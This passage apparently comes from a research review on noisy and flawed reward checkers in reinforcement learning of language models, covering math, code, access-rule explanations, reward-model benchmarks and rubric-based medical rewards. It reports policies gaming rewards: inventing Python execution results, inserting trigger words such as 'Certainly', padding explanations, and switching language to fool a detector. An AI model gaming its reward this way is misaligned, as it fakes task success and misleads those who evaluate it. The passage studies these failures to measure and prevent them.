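At 50% noise, the test results carry no information, yet the policy still improved from 0.487 to a best score of 0.599. The researchers added no noise to one part of the reward, a penalty for responses without a code block. This penalty may also explain some of the progress at lower noise rates.

Reversing a whole group is a mild form of noise. It turns the standardized rewards $A$ into $-A$, so if it happens with probability $p$, their average is $(1-2p)A$, which has the same sign as $A$ for any $p$ below one half. At a rate of 10%, reversing whole groups lowered the policy's best score by about 1 point, compared with 3.6 points for reversing all the results of individual programs and 4.6 for reversing single test results. These comparisons rest on only two runs each.

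One likely reason is that the two errors have different effects on problems the policy has already mastered. If all 16 programs are correct, reversing all their rewards leaves the rewards equal, so the error has no effect on training. If the checker wrongly fails just one of them, that correct program gets a standardized reward of about −3.9, and training strongly discourages it.

In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the checker's false positive and false negative rates separately. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, set each rate between 0 and 50%, and ran each setting once. They conclude that false negatives do more damage than false positives, and that generating more outputs per problem doesn't close the gap.

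The equations they fitted to their results don't support the first conclusion. For the larger model's final accuracy, the part that depends on the error rates is

$$-0.94(\rho^+)^2 - 1.98\,\rho^+\rho^- - 1.05(\rho^-)^2 + 0.57\rho^+ + 0.58\rho^-$$

This is very close to $-(\rho^+ + \rho^-)^2 + 0.57(\rho^+ + \rho^-)$, so accuracy depends almost entirely on the sum of the two rates, as the derivation predicts. In the equation for the smaller model, false positives are more harmful than false negatives. At a rate of 30%, false positives alone lower final accuracy by about 6 points, and false negatives alone lower it by about 2.

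The larger model's equation also predicts that a 30% rate of either error improves accuracy by about 8 points, which is probably an artifact of the fit. If accuracy stays level at low error rates and then drops steeply, a quadratic curve fitted to the data will have a false peak.

The second conclusion is better supported, but more outputs per problem do help. Doubling the outputs adds about 3 points for the larger model. That model did better with 64 outputs per problem and both error rates at 30% than with 4 outputs and a perfect checker.

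Other evidence on which error is worse is mixed. Gupta and Joshi cite a code experiment in which false positives did more harm than false negatives when the sum of the two rates was the same. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, random false positives hurt a Qwen model more than random false negatives did, but the opposite was true for an OLMo model.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

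Egashira and colleagues used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can generate and check without limit. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table shows how often the trained models got new sums right. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got 20.6% right and OLMo3-7B got 16.2%.

| Damage to the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
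| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of the right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

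Random errors mostly delayed learning, though a checker that rejected half of OLMo's correct answers left it well behind at the end of training. Systematic false negatives also caused only a delay, because the policy learned to avoid the rejected format and then improved as usual.

Systematic false positives did lasting harm. When "Certainly" triggered them, the policy started its outputs with that word and usually still did the arithmetic. Learning then plateaued because nearly every output in a group got the same reward. When "python" triggered them, the policy learned to write Python code and invent the result of running it. In one example, it gave −33.054 for the sum above, which is 79.637. Training reinforced this behavior until accuracy collapsed.

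To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They standardize the exact checker's rewards within each group, as GRPO does, and average them over the outputs that contain the trigger. A positive value means these outputs are right more often than the rest of their group.

They tested this with about 60 three-word phrases, training a separate policy for each. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. When the checker accepted anything containing "reason step by", which comes from the prompt, the policy repeated the prompt endlessly and its accuracy fell to 2%. Phrases with a positive advantage led to a plateau even if they were fairly rare at first, because training on right answers made them more common. Rare phrases with a negative advantage mostly disappeared before they did harm. With "let me verify", the policy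 reached 89% accuracy.

The overall error rate would have predicted these outcomes poorly. One checker rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all right answers. This only delayed training, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo added repetitive words that confused the language detector. Another test used two variants of the checker that accepts near misses, one accepting only near misses above the right answer and the other only those below it. Both variants accept fewer wrong answers than the original, yet the policies did worse, probably because training pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

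With the exact checker used on one training step in ten, policies that would otherwise have plateaued still improved, but later. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work, so a trigger's presence doesn't show that the policy has stopped solving the task.

### Errors that a policy can't trigger

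The errors in these experiments are artificial, and the systematic ones follow simple rules that apply to every question, whereas many faults in real test suites affect only one task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP tasks, once with the original tests and once with repaired ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems differed by only 0.20. Rewards for wrong programs also didn't become more common over 800 steps. A wrong program that passes one task's weak tests usually won't pass another's, so the policy had no general trick to learn.

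Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the studies they review that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. This reconciles several results that seem to conflict. Plesner and colleagues found that training tolerates noise when they flipped test results at random. When they replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter language model that predicted whether programs would pass, the judge's reward rose while the real score peaked at 0.704 and then fell. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the real score reached 0.871. They trained with each judge only once, but a learned judge's errors are unlikely to be random.

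The starting model also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on MATH-500 after training with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without noise. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although the derivation predicts only slower learning at that noise level.

In another experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained on random rewards, compared with 29.1 on correct ones, even though random rewards teach nothing about correctness according to the derivation. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the model may have seen the test problems before. When given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could complete the rest for more than half of them. Qwen results on MATH-500 are therefore weak evidence that noise is harmless. Egashira and colleagues avoid this problem by using freshly generated sums.

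### A task where the right reasons are computable

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* includes an access-request task in which a program can check a policy's reasons as well as its decisions. The rules allow or block an AI agent's request based on ten features, such as the user's role, the target website and whether the data includes passwords. The model receives the rules, the request and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

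A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and that would no longer guarantee it if any feature were removed. Suppose the rules block any request that sends passwords to a public website, and an intern with two earlier violations makes such a request. The reason for the block is "passwords" and "public website", and the intern's role and record are irrelevant.

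The exact reward is the harmonic mean (F1) of precision and recall, minus penalties for excess length or a wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to a valid reason, and recall is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers. An explanation that cites only the two right features gets 1. One that cites eight features, including those two, has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so it gets 0.4.

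The researchers damaged this reward in seven ways:

- The outcome-only checker reads only the decision.
- The sufficiency proxy tests whether the cited features settle the decision.
- The recall-only checker leaves out precision.
- The noisy checker randomly changes which features count as cited.
- The coarse checker treats related features as the same.
- The outdated checker uses a copy of the rules with one rule missing.
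- In the last version, a language model decides which features the explanation cites.

Before training, they audited each checker by its selection error, the share of explanation pairs in which the damaged checker prefers the one with the lower exact reward, counting ties as half. They wrote the explanations from templates, so they knew exactly which features each one cited. Some were faithful, and others were incomplete, padded with every feature, or wrong. They also measured whether each checker's scores were too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic). The audit doesn't need a policy.

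### Four outcomes from seven checkers

The policy was Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned to write such explanations and then trained for 150 steps. The table shows its exact reward on 96 requests under rules it hadn't trained on. The reward was 0.731 before this training. Where there are two figures, they come from two runs.

| Training checker | Selection error | Average bias | Exact reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
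| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Coarse | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

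Training on the sufficiency proxy or the recall-only checker led to padding. By the end of the first sufficiency run, the proxy reward was 0.940, while the exact reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation cited eight features when only three mattered, and the proxy gave it a perfect score because adding features can't make a sufficient set insufficient. The explanations didn't get longer, so a monitor that tracked only length would have missed the padding.

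The outcome-only checker gave the policy almost nothing to learn from. In most groups, every explanation stated the right decision and got the same reward, so 137 of the 150 steps made no update. Rewards became uniform this quickly partly because the prompt already contains the decision. In mathematics, the policy has to find the answer, so an answer check stays informative for longer.

Noise diluted the reward. The 15% noise rate isn't comparable with Plesner and colleagues' rate because it applies to each of ten features, so it affects about 80% of explanations. The effect of the noise also depended on the training method. In an earlier setup that didn't limit the size of updates, the exact reward fell to 0.083 with the same noise, though that figure comes from only eight requests.

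The coarse, outdated and language-model checkers did little or no harm. The outdated checker's scores were far too low by the end, but it still ranked explanations almost correctly, and GRPO learns mostly from rankings. The language model had an easy task because it only had to identify which features an explanation mentioned, and a program then checked whether they were the right ones. Its single run is weak evidence about judges that have to assess the reasons themselves.

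The paper concludes that optimistic checkers do 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same selection error, after adjusting for the number of training steps that changed the policy. Without that adjustment, the difference disappears in these runs. The sufficiency proxy and the 15% noise have similar selection errors, and policies trained with either ended about 0.2 below those trained on the exact reward. The optimistic checkers did the same damage in fewer updates.

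### What replicated

The researchers then rebuilt the training code in a second framework and tried eight configurations, including a different model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency proxy did harm in all 10 comparisons with an exact control, and in 7 the harm was more than twice its standard error. As before, the policies cited too many features, and the coarse and outdated checkers were nearly harmless.

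Optimistic checkers also did more harm in the unadjusted results here. With one of the Qwen configurations, the recall-only checker reduced performance by 0.122 and the sufficiency proxy by 0.083, compared with 0.018 for 15% noise. The adjusted ratio was 3.2, but its confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

The size of the damage did not replicate. Policies trained on the sufficiency proxy lost an average of 0.218 in reward in the original runs, but only between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. The researchers tested several explanations, including the number of trainable parameters and numerical precision, and none accounted for the difference. A selection error can therefore suggest which checkers are dangerous, but it can't predict how much reward a policy will lose.

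### Gold for reasons as well as answers

The main advance for research on process reward models (PRMs) is having exact ground-truth labels for the reasons themselves, which an ordinary answer check can't provide. In the sufficiency runs, checking only the decision would have found nothing wrong.

A reward that credits every relevant reason and never penalizes irrelevant ones resembles a sum of positive PRM step scores, which also led to padding when policies trained on it in mathematics. An audit like this one could compare a PRM's scores for sound, padded and incomplete solutions before anyone trains on them. However, the paper didn't test a trained PRM.

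It also did not train any policy with more than about 4 billion parameters, and choosing from ten known features is much simpler than writing a proof. The program that reads the explanations detects only which features they mention, so it doesn't catch explanations that name the right features but connect them badly.

The researchers also converted 14 public sets of access rules to the same format. The audit again rated the outcome-only checker as close to chance and the sufficiency proxy as optimistic. But most decisions in these sets depend on only one or two features, and the untrained model already scored 0.759. This left so little room for improvement through training that none of the damage was distinguishable from zero.

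## Does robustness in math and code predict robustness in chat?

A developer choosing a reward model for chat can test the candidates on math using only some compute, whereas testing them on chat takes thousands of human votes. The math test helps only if the reward models that do well in math also do well in chat.

A reward model can do well by being accurate or by being robust. It is accurate if it usually ranks a better response above a worse one, and robust if its top choices stay good as the search becomes more intensive. Suppose one reward model picks a correct answer on 80% of problems when choosing from 4 samples but on only 60% when choosing from 1,000, while another goes from 72% to 75%. The first is better with 4 samples, but the second is more robust.

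Two predictions remain to be tested. The first is that accuracy on checkable tasks predicts how good a chat policy will be. The second is that if the gold score falls late or hardly at all when a policy is optimized against a reward model in math and code, the same will happen in chat. Most studies test only the first, and accuracy is a poor substitute for robustness. Wen and colleagues used ten reward models as gold for one another and concluded that accuracy alone may not fully reflect overoptimization. Kim and colleagues' extension to code and safety examined each domain separately, so it tests neither prediction.

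### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides the best test of the first prediction. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for training a policy on a reward model built from human preferences. The paper's benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has a checkable part and a human part.

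The checkable part draws on five existing benchmarks: MATH, MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (code) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check). Four language models wrote 32 responses to each prompt. The researchers dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were right, which left 2,555 prompts. They measured how often each reward model ranked a right response above a wrong one, and how often its top choice was right for every pool size from 1 to 32 responses. Many reward models got worse on MBPP-Plus as the pool grew.

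The human part consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two anonymous models. A reward model's accuracy on this part is the share of votes it agrees with, excluding ties.

To find out which scores matter, Frick and colleagues trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of nine reward models. The policy generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, most of them from Chatbot Arena. The response the reward model scored highest became the preferred response, and a randomly chosen one became the rejected response. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the policy more likely to produce the preferred responses relative to the rejected ones. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 blind votes on the resulting policies and three models without this training.

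In the table below, the fall from peak is the highest accuracy on the best-of-k curve minus the accuracy at 32 samples, in percentage points, averaged over the five benchmarks and four language models. The Arena score is for the trained policy. The untrained policy scored 1178.

| Reward model | MATH accuracy | MBPP-Plus accuracy | Fall from peak | Agreement with human votes | Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
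| Athene-RM-70B | 79% | 68% | 2.9 | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 71% | 62% | 3.7 | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 73% | 44% | 5.6 | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 68% | 74% | 3.4 | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 71% | 54% | 3.8 | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 52% | 4.4 | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 63% | 59% | 3.8 | 56.6% | 1173 |
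| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 70% | 58% | 2.7 | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 65% | 49% | 3.9 | 59.3% | 1172 |

The differences in chat quality are modest. The top and bottom policies in the table are 44 points apart, which means that users would prefer the top one about 56% of the time. Training with four of the nine reward models left the policy's chat quality roughly unchanged.

Frick and colleagues found that mathematics was the most predictive of the five checkable domains, and that agreement with human votes predicted Arena scores better overall than correctness did. Correlations computed from their tables mostly support these findings. Accuracy on MATH correlates with the Arena score at 0.75, MMLU-Pro at 0.49, MBPP-Plus at 0.41, and IFEval and GPQA at about 0.15 each. Average accuracy over the five domains correlates at 0.60, and agreement with human votes at 0.71.

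MATH alone therefore did at least as well as the human votes, but nine models are too few to distinguish 0.75 from 0.71. The 95% confidence interval for the MATH figure runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. Without Athene-RM-70B, which is first on both measures, the correlation drops to 0.61. The nine models come from six developers, and models from the same developer probably share training data, so the sample is effectively smaller than nine.

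Users may vote for a response because it is long or neatly formatted, so Frick and colleagues also computed Arena scores that adjust for length and formatting. They report that the adjustment slightly weakened the correlation with agreement on human votes but didn't change the correlation with correctness, which suggests that correctness is a better guide to quality apart from style. But the difference is very small in the published tables, where the correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.66 for human votes and from 0.75 to 0.72 for MATH.

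### Where correctness and chat quality part ways

InternLM2-7B-Reward scores the wrong program higher 56% of the time on MBPP-Plus, yet it produced the third-best chat policy. One likely reason is a bias toward longer responses. A dummy reward model that always scores the longer response higher is right only 31% of the time on MBPP-Plus, where longer programs are usually wrong, but it matches 60% of human votes. A reward model that favors length would therefore lose accuracy in code and gain it in chat. InternLM2-7B-Reward seems to favor length, since it matches only 46% of the votes in which users chose the shorter response. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because its policy still ranks third after the adjustment for style.

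Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, by contrast, has the best accuracy on code but agrees with human votes slightly less often than the dummy does. Its policy came fourth, so in this case code accuracy predicted chat performance better than agreement with human votes did.

Training with InternLM2-20B-Reward worked poorly, and neither kind of test did much to predict this. The model averages 63% over the five checkable domains, third-best of the nine, while the smaller InternLM2 reward model averages 60%. The larger model also agrees with 61% of human votes. But users rated the policy trained with it 31 points below the one trained with the smaller model, and no better than the untrained policy.

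### Does a smaller fall predict a better chat policy?

The fall from peak is the closest thing to a measure of robustness in this data, and its correlation with the Arena score is 0.03. InternLM2-7B-Reward had the largest fall and one of the best policies, while InternLM2-20B-Reward had the smallest fall and one of the worst policies.

This is weak evidence that robustness doesn't carry over. Leaving out just InternLM2-7B-Reward changes the correlation to −0.36, the direction we'd expect if robust reward models made better policies. The measure is also flawed. If a reward model ranks wrong programs above right ones more often than not, its accuracy tends to fall as soon as there are two samples to choose from, which reflects ordinary inaccuracy rather than the late decline that a harder search produces. A pool of 32 responses, or 2.5 nats of KL divergence, is also too small to reveal most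 rare flaws.

The chat side of the experiment hardly tests robustness either. In this version of DPO, the reward model ranks only responses that the untrained policy wrote. If training makes some trick more common, the reward model doesn't score the new responses, so it can't reinforce the trick further as it would in PPO or GRPO. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may be more prone to overoptimization and may need a reward model with different qualities. They suggest that the best-of-k measures, which predicted little here, could be more useful for such methods.

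One of their results does suggest that robustness matters. They split the human votes into categories such as hard prompts, coding and mathematics, and tried different ways of combining a reward model's accuracies on them. The combined score correlated best with the Arena score, at 0.80, when it gave the most weight to the weakest categories. They attribute this to a policy's ability to exploit a weakness in any one domain during training. If so, a good average in mathematics and code could hide a weakness that matters for chat. But they found this result by trying many combinations on nine models, so it needs a fresh test.

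### The policy matters as well as the reward model

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested far more reward models and used PPO as well as best-of-n. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (whether a response stays on topic) and ties (whether a reward model treats equally good answers alike). In most domains, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four.

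The best-of-n experiment used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses on seven tasks. The models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on these tasks. Factuality was the most predictive domain, and mathematics scores predicted results in mathematics and code especially well. But only one of the seven tasks, AlpacaEval 2, is a chat benchmark. The others have reference answers, tests or rules, so the correlation mostly describes how well one set of checkable tasks predicts another.

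Even that relationship depended on the policy. Malik and colleagues used a fairly weak one, Tulu 3 8B SFT, because stronger policies got too many of the 16 responses right. With the stronger policies, reward models' results on the different tasks were no longer correlated. If a reward model's performance on one task barely predicts its performance on the others when the policy is strong, a mathematics test may be a poor guide to chat for the policies that developers most want to train.

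They then trained the same weak policy by PPO with each of 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks. These are five of the 17. The untrained policy averages 54.1. Tulu and Skywork are the two preference datasets.

| Reward model's starting point and training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Tulu and Skywork data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
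| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu and Skywork data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Skywork data | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data with labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model in the top row was the best of all 17 at choosing among samples, but PPO with it barely improved the policy. Another reward model scored 23 points lower on the benchmark, yet the policy trained with it gained about 6 points. Malik and colleagues attribute this mainly to lineage. A reward model worked much better in PPO if it started from the same model family as the policy. Training the reward model and the policy on similar prompts also helped. Among reward models that matched the policy in both respects, benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 led to nearly the same PPO result.

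Three of the 17 reward models were deliberately trained on reversed labels to make them bad. Without them, the correlation between best-of-16 results and PPO results is −0.54. The negative sign comes largely from the three Llama-based reward models, so it doesn't mean that better reranking generally leads to worse training. But it does show that, even within math and code, results from one optimization method can mislead a developer about another.

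Malik and colleagues also ran PPE on their reward models. Scores on its checkable and human parts had a more encouraging correlation of 0.93, but the same three bad models inflate that figure. Without them, it is 0.63. Predicting that a reward model with reversed labels will do badly everywhere is much easier than ranking reward models that all work.

Lineage may also have affected Frick and colleagues' results. Their policy was a Llama model, and three of the four reward models with the lowest Arena scores come from other families, compared with only one of the top five. Some of the apparent link between math and chat could therefore come from how well each reward model suited the policy.

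These PPO results don't measure overoptimization, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, which would hide any later collapse.

### Changing a reward model's robustness on purpose

Comparing existing reward models leaves many differences uncontrolled, so Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, trained one reward model in several ways and tested each version on reasoning and chat. To measure robustness, they changed the wording or format of a prompt and its two responses in ways that shouldn't affect which response is better, so a robust reward model should still prefer the same one. The 28 kinds of change include paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks.

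All of the public reward models tested were brittle in this sense. In the mathematics part of RewardBench, every right solution gives its answer in a box, while every wrong one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%, so its high score had come partly from recognizing the format.

To make a reward model more robust, Wu and colleagues trained it to give a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ similar scores. For a prompt $x$ and a human rating $s$, the training loss is

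$$(\mathrm{RM}(x,y) - s)^2 + \alpha\,(\mathrm{RM}(x,y) - \mathrm{RM}(x,\tilde{y}))^2$$

The first term is the usual one, and the second penalizes any difference between the two scores. The weight $\alpha$ is 10. The training data were open-ended conversations, with no examples aimed specifically at math or code. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy drops when the inputs change.

| Type of prompt | Ordinary training | With the paraphrase penalty | Reduction in the drop |
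|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15.3 | 7.9 | 48% |
| Difficult chat | 16.6 | 8.7 | 48% |
| Safety | 9.2 | 5.8 | 37% |
| Mathematics and code | 20.7 | 15.8 | 24% |

Robustness gained from chat data carried over to mathematics and code at about half the strength. This is the most direct evidence here that robustness in the two domains has a common cause, but a developer who tests on mathematics needs evidence that robustness carries over from mathematics to chat. Part of the improvement comes from a lower starting point, because the penalty reduced accuracy on unchanged inputs by 2 to 6 points. Accuracy on the changed inputs still rose by about 3 to 4 points in every category except safety, where it fell by 2.

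The more robust reward model also produced better chat responses, as judged by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The judge compared responses that the robust and ordinary reward models chose from 64 samples, and responses from policies fine-tuned on such choices. In every setting, it preferred the robust reward model's results more often, in up to 59% of comparisons. The results cover only choices from 64 samples, so they don't show whether the robust reward model would also decline later under a harder search.

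Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried a different change in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They use "over-optimization" to mean that a reward model overfits its training data, so it gets better at judging familiar prompts and responses and worse at judging new ones. A reward model computes its score from a list of internal activations, and they found that the overall size of these activations varied too much between responses, which produced extreme scores. To correct this, they added a penalty that pushes the scores in each training batch to sum to zero.

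With good training data, this raised accuracy by more than 5% on the complex tasks in RM-Bench, a benchmark that covers mathematics and code as well as chat and safety. Reinforcement learning with the new reward model then gave a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, with responses 40% shorter, which suggests that padding raised the reward less than before. So, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment, one change helped both on a partly checkable benchmark and in chat. But both studies compare a reward model with and without a remedy, and a remedy can help in both domains even if the reward model that is most robust in mathematics isn't the most robust in chat.

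The more recent *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also addresses training with verifiable rewards. It proposes a method for preventing reward hacking, but warns that its theory covers only some kinds of hacking, so users would still have to monitor for the others.

### A study that would answer the question

None of the experiments described here follows one set of reward models past the peak in both domains. A study could do this with about 30 reward models, all from the policy's own family so that lineage doesn't confound the results. The researchers would vary the models' size, training data, label noise and regularization so that some are much more robust than others. With 30 models, a correlation of 0.7 would have a confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.85, far narrower than with nine.

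Researchers would then use each reward model to train the same starting policy in separate runs on math, code and chat, with the same algorithm and no early stopping. In math and code, they would use the answer checker to measure the peak accuracy, when it occurred and how much of the gain later disappeared. In chat, people would compare responses from the policy's best and last checkpoints. Researchers could choose the best checkpoint using a gold model unrelated to the reward models, but they would need human votes to determine whether quality really fell.

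Detecting a 55% preference for the earlier checkpoint takes about 780 votes per reward model, or about 23,000 for all 30, roughly twice as many as Frick and colleagues collected. People voting quickly might also favor responses from models that have learned to mislead them, so a smaller group of raters should have time to check the facts.

The main analysis would test whether, among reward models of similar accuracy, the decline in math and code predicts the decline in chat. If accuracy varied, a positive result could just mean that more accurate reward models do better in every domain.

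Every reward model would need at least two runs per domain, because chance differences between runs hide real relationships. If $\rho$ is the true correlation, and $q_m$ and $q_c$ are the correlations between repeated runs in mathematics and in chat, the study would observe about

$$r = \rho\sqrt{q_m q_c}$$

If repeated runs correlate at only 0.6 in each domain, even a perfect relationship would look like a correlation of 0.6.

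Adding a few reward models with a planted flaw, such as a bonus for length, would test whether the experiment can detect a weakness known to exist in both domains. If it can't, a low correlation among the other 30 would be weak evidence that robustness doesn't carry over.

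## Are chat rewards exploited in the same ways?

Comparisons of reward models haven't settled whether robustness in math carries over to chat, but we can also compare the exploits themselves. If policies exploit chat rewards in the same ways as math rewards, developers can at least use math tests to learn what to look for in chat.

### Reasons to expect the same exploits, and reasons to doubt it

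Reward models for math and chat are usually the same kind of language model, and developers sometimes use one model for both. The training algorithms are also the same. Reward models in both settings respond to surface features. For example, one had learned to recognize the boxed answers in RewardBench.

The way a policy finds an exploit also seems general. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw in a learned checker a math policy would exploit first. They studied 14 patterns, including a lone brace and a bare claim that the answer is correct. For each pattern, they measured how often the policy wrote it before training and how often the checker accepted it. They call the product of these two rates the pattern's exposure.

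Suppose 1% of a policy's outputs consist only of "Thought process:", and the checker accepts 60% of them. Another 0.2% consist of a lone brace, and the checker accepts 90% of those. The exposures (frequency times acceptance rate) are 0.6% and 0.18%, so "Thought process:" should spread first, although the checker accepts the brace at a higher rate.

Policies exploited the checker in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern that the checker accepted most often came first in only 6. The researchers had fine-tuned the policy to write these patterns more often, because they appeared in only 19 of 174,760 ordinary outputs. But the calculation isn't specific to math.

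In the math and code tasks, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, but this may not hold for chat. On hard problems, a trick that the reward model accepts is often the only output in its group to get any reward. A chat judge gives most responses partial credit, so a trick would rarely have that advantage.

Results from math and code may not carry over to chat, where a response has no clear line between right and wrong and can improve in one respect while getting worse in another. If training makes medical advice more complete but less accurate, whether the policy has exploited the reward depends on how much each quality matters. The gold judgment in chat also usually comes from a person or a language model, and earlier experiments showed that a policy can mislead either.

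### Training on rubrics in medicine and science

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by researchers at Scale AI, examines rewards based on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a response. A language model called the training verifier decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and science questions, using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). As the gold standard, they used a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6).

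The panel and the verifier applied the same rubrics to the same responses, so any gap between their scores comes from how they judge. The paper calls this verifier failure. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
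| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

This measure can be high even when the policy isn't learning anything. Suppose a policy has stopped changing and meets 30 of 100 criteria. At each check, the verifier wrongly credits a random tenth of the 70 unmet criteria and misses a random twentieth of the 30 met ones. At the next check, it will newly credit about six unmet criteria and one or two met ones, so about 80% of the newly credited criteria are unmet. The measure can therefore rise because the policy has stopped improving.

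The reward curves are better evidence. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36, while the verifier's score kept rising. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that GPT-4.1 grades using criteria written by physicians, the policy's score peaked at 0.293 and ended at 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong verifier, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The decline with the weak verifier was mild compared with the math runs in which accuracy fell to zero.

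The paper doesn't treat the panel as ground truth, and its comparison with human experts supports that caution. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the experts, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, as did the strong verifier, gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. Some of the strong verifier's "failures" may therefore be disagreements between equally good judges.

A verifier can also apply a bad rubric correctly. To test for this, the researchers had the panel models compare responses from the trained and original policies, with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 after training, but factual accuracy fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

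The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to including something and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. The recall-only checker in the access-request experiment had the same imbalance, and it also led to padding. Because that experiment had exact gold, the similarity is a good reason to think this particular problem occurs in both settings.

The size of the reversal is less certain, because the instructions for judging without the rubric favored the original policy's style. Judges had to rate conciseness as one of five qualities, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. On HealthBench prompts, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24, compared with 1.02 on the paper's own prompts.

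The paper also describes a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, although the verifier's score was still rising.

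### Can the same errors fool several judges?

Using judges from three companies protects against the quirks of any one judge, but not against weaknesses they share. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on GSM8K, where an exact check can show whether the judges are wrong. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy judged its own answers without seeing the reference answers and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. The answer format discouraged reasoning, which kept accuracy low.

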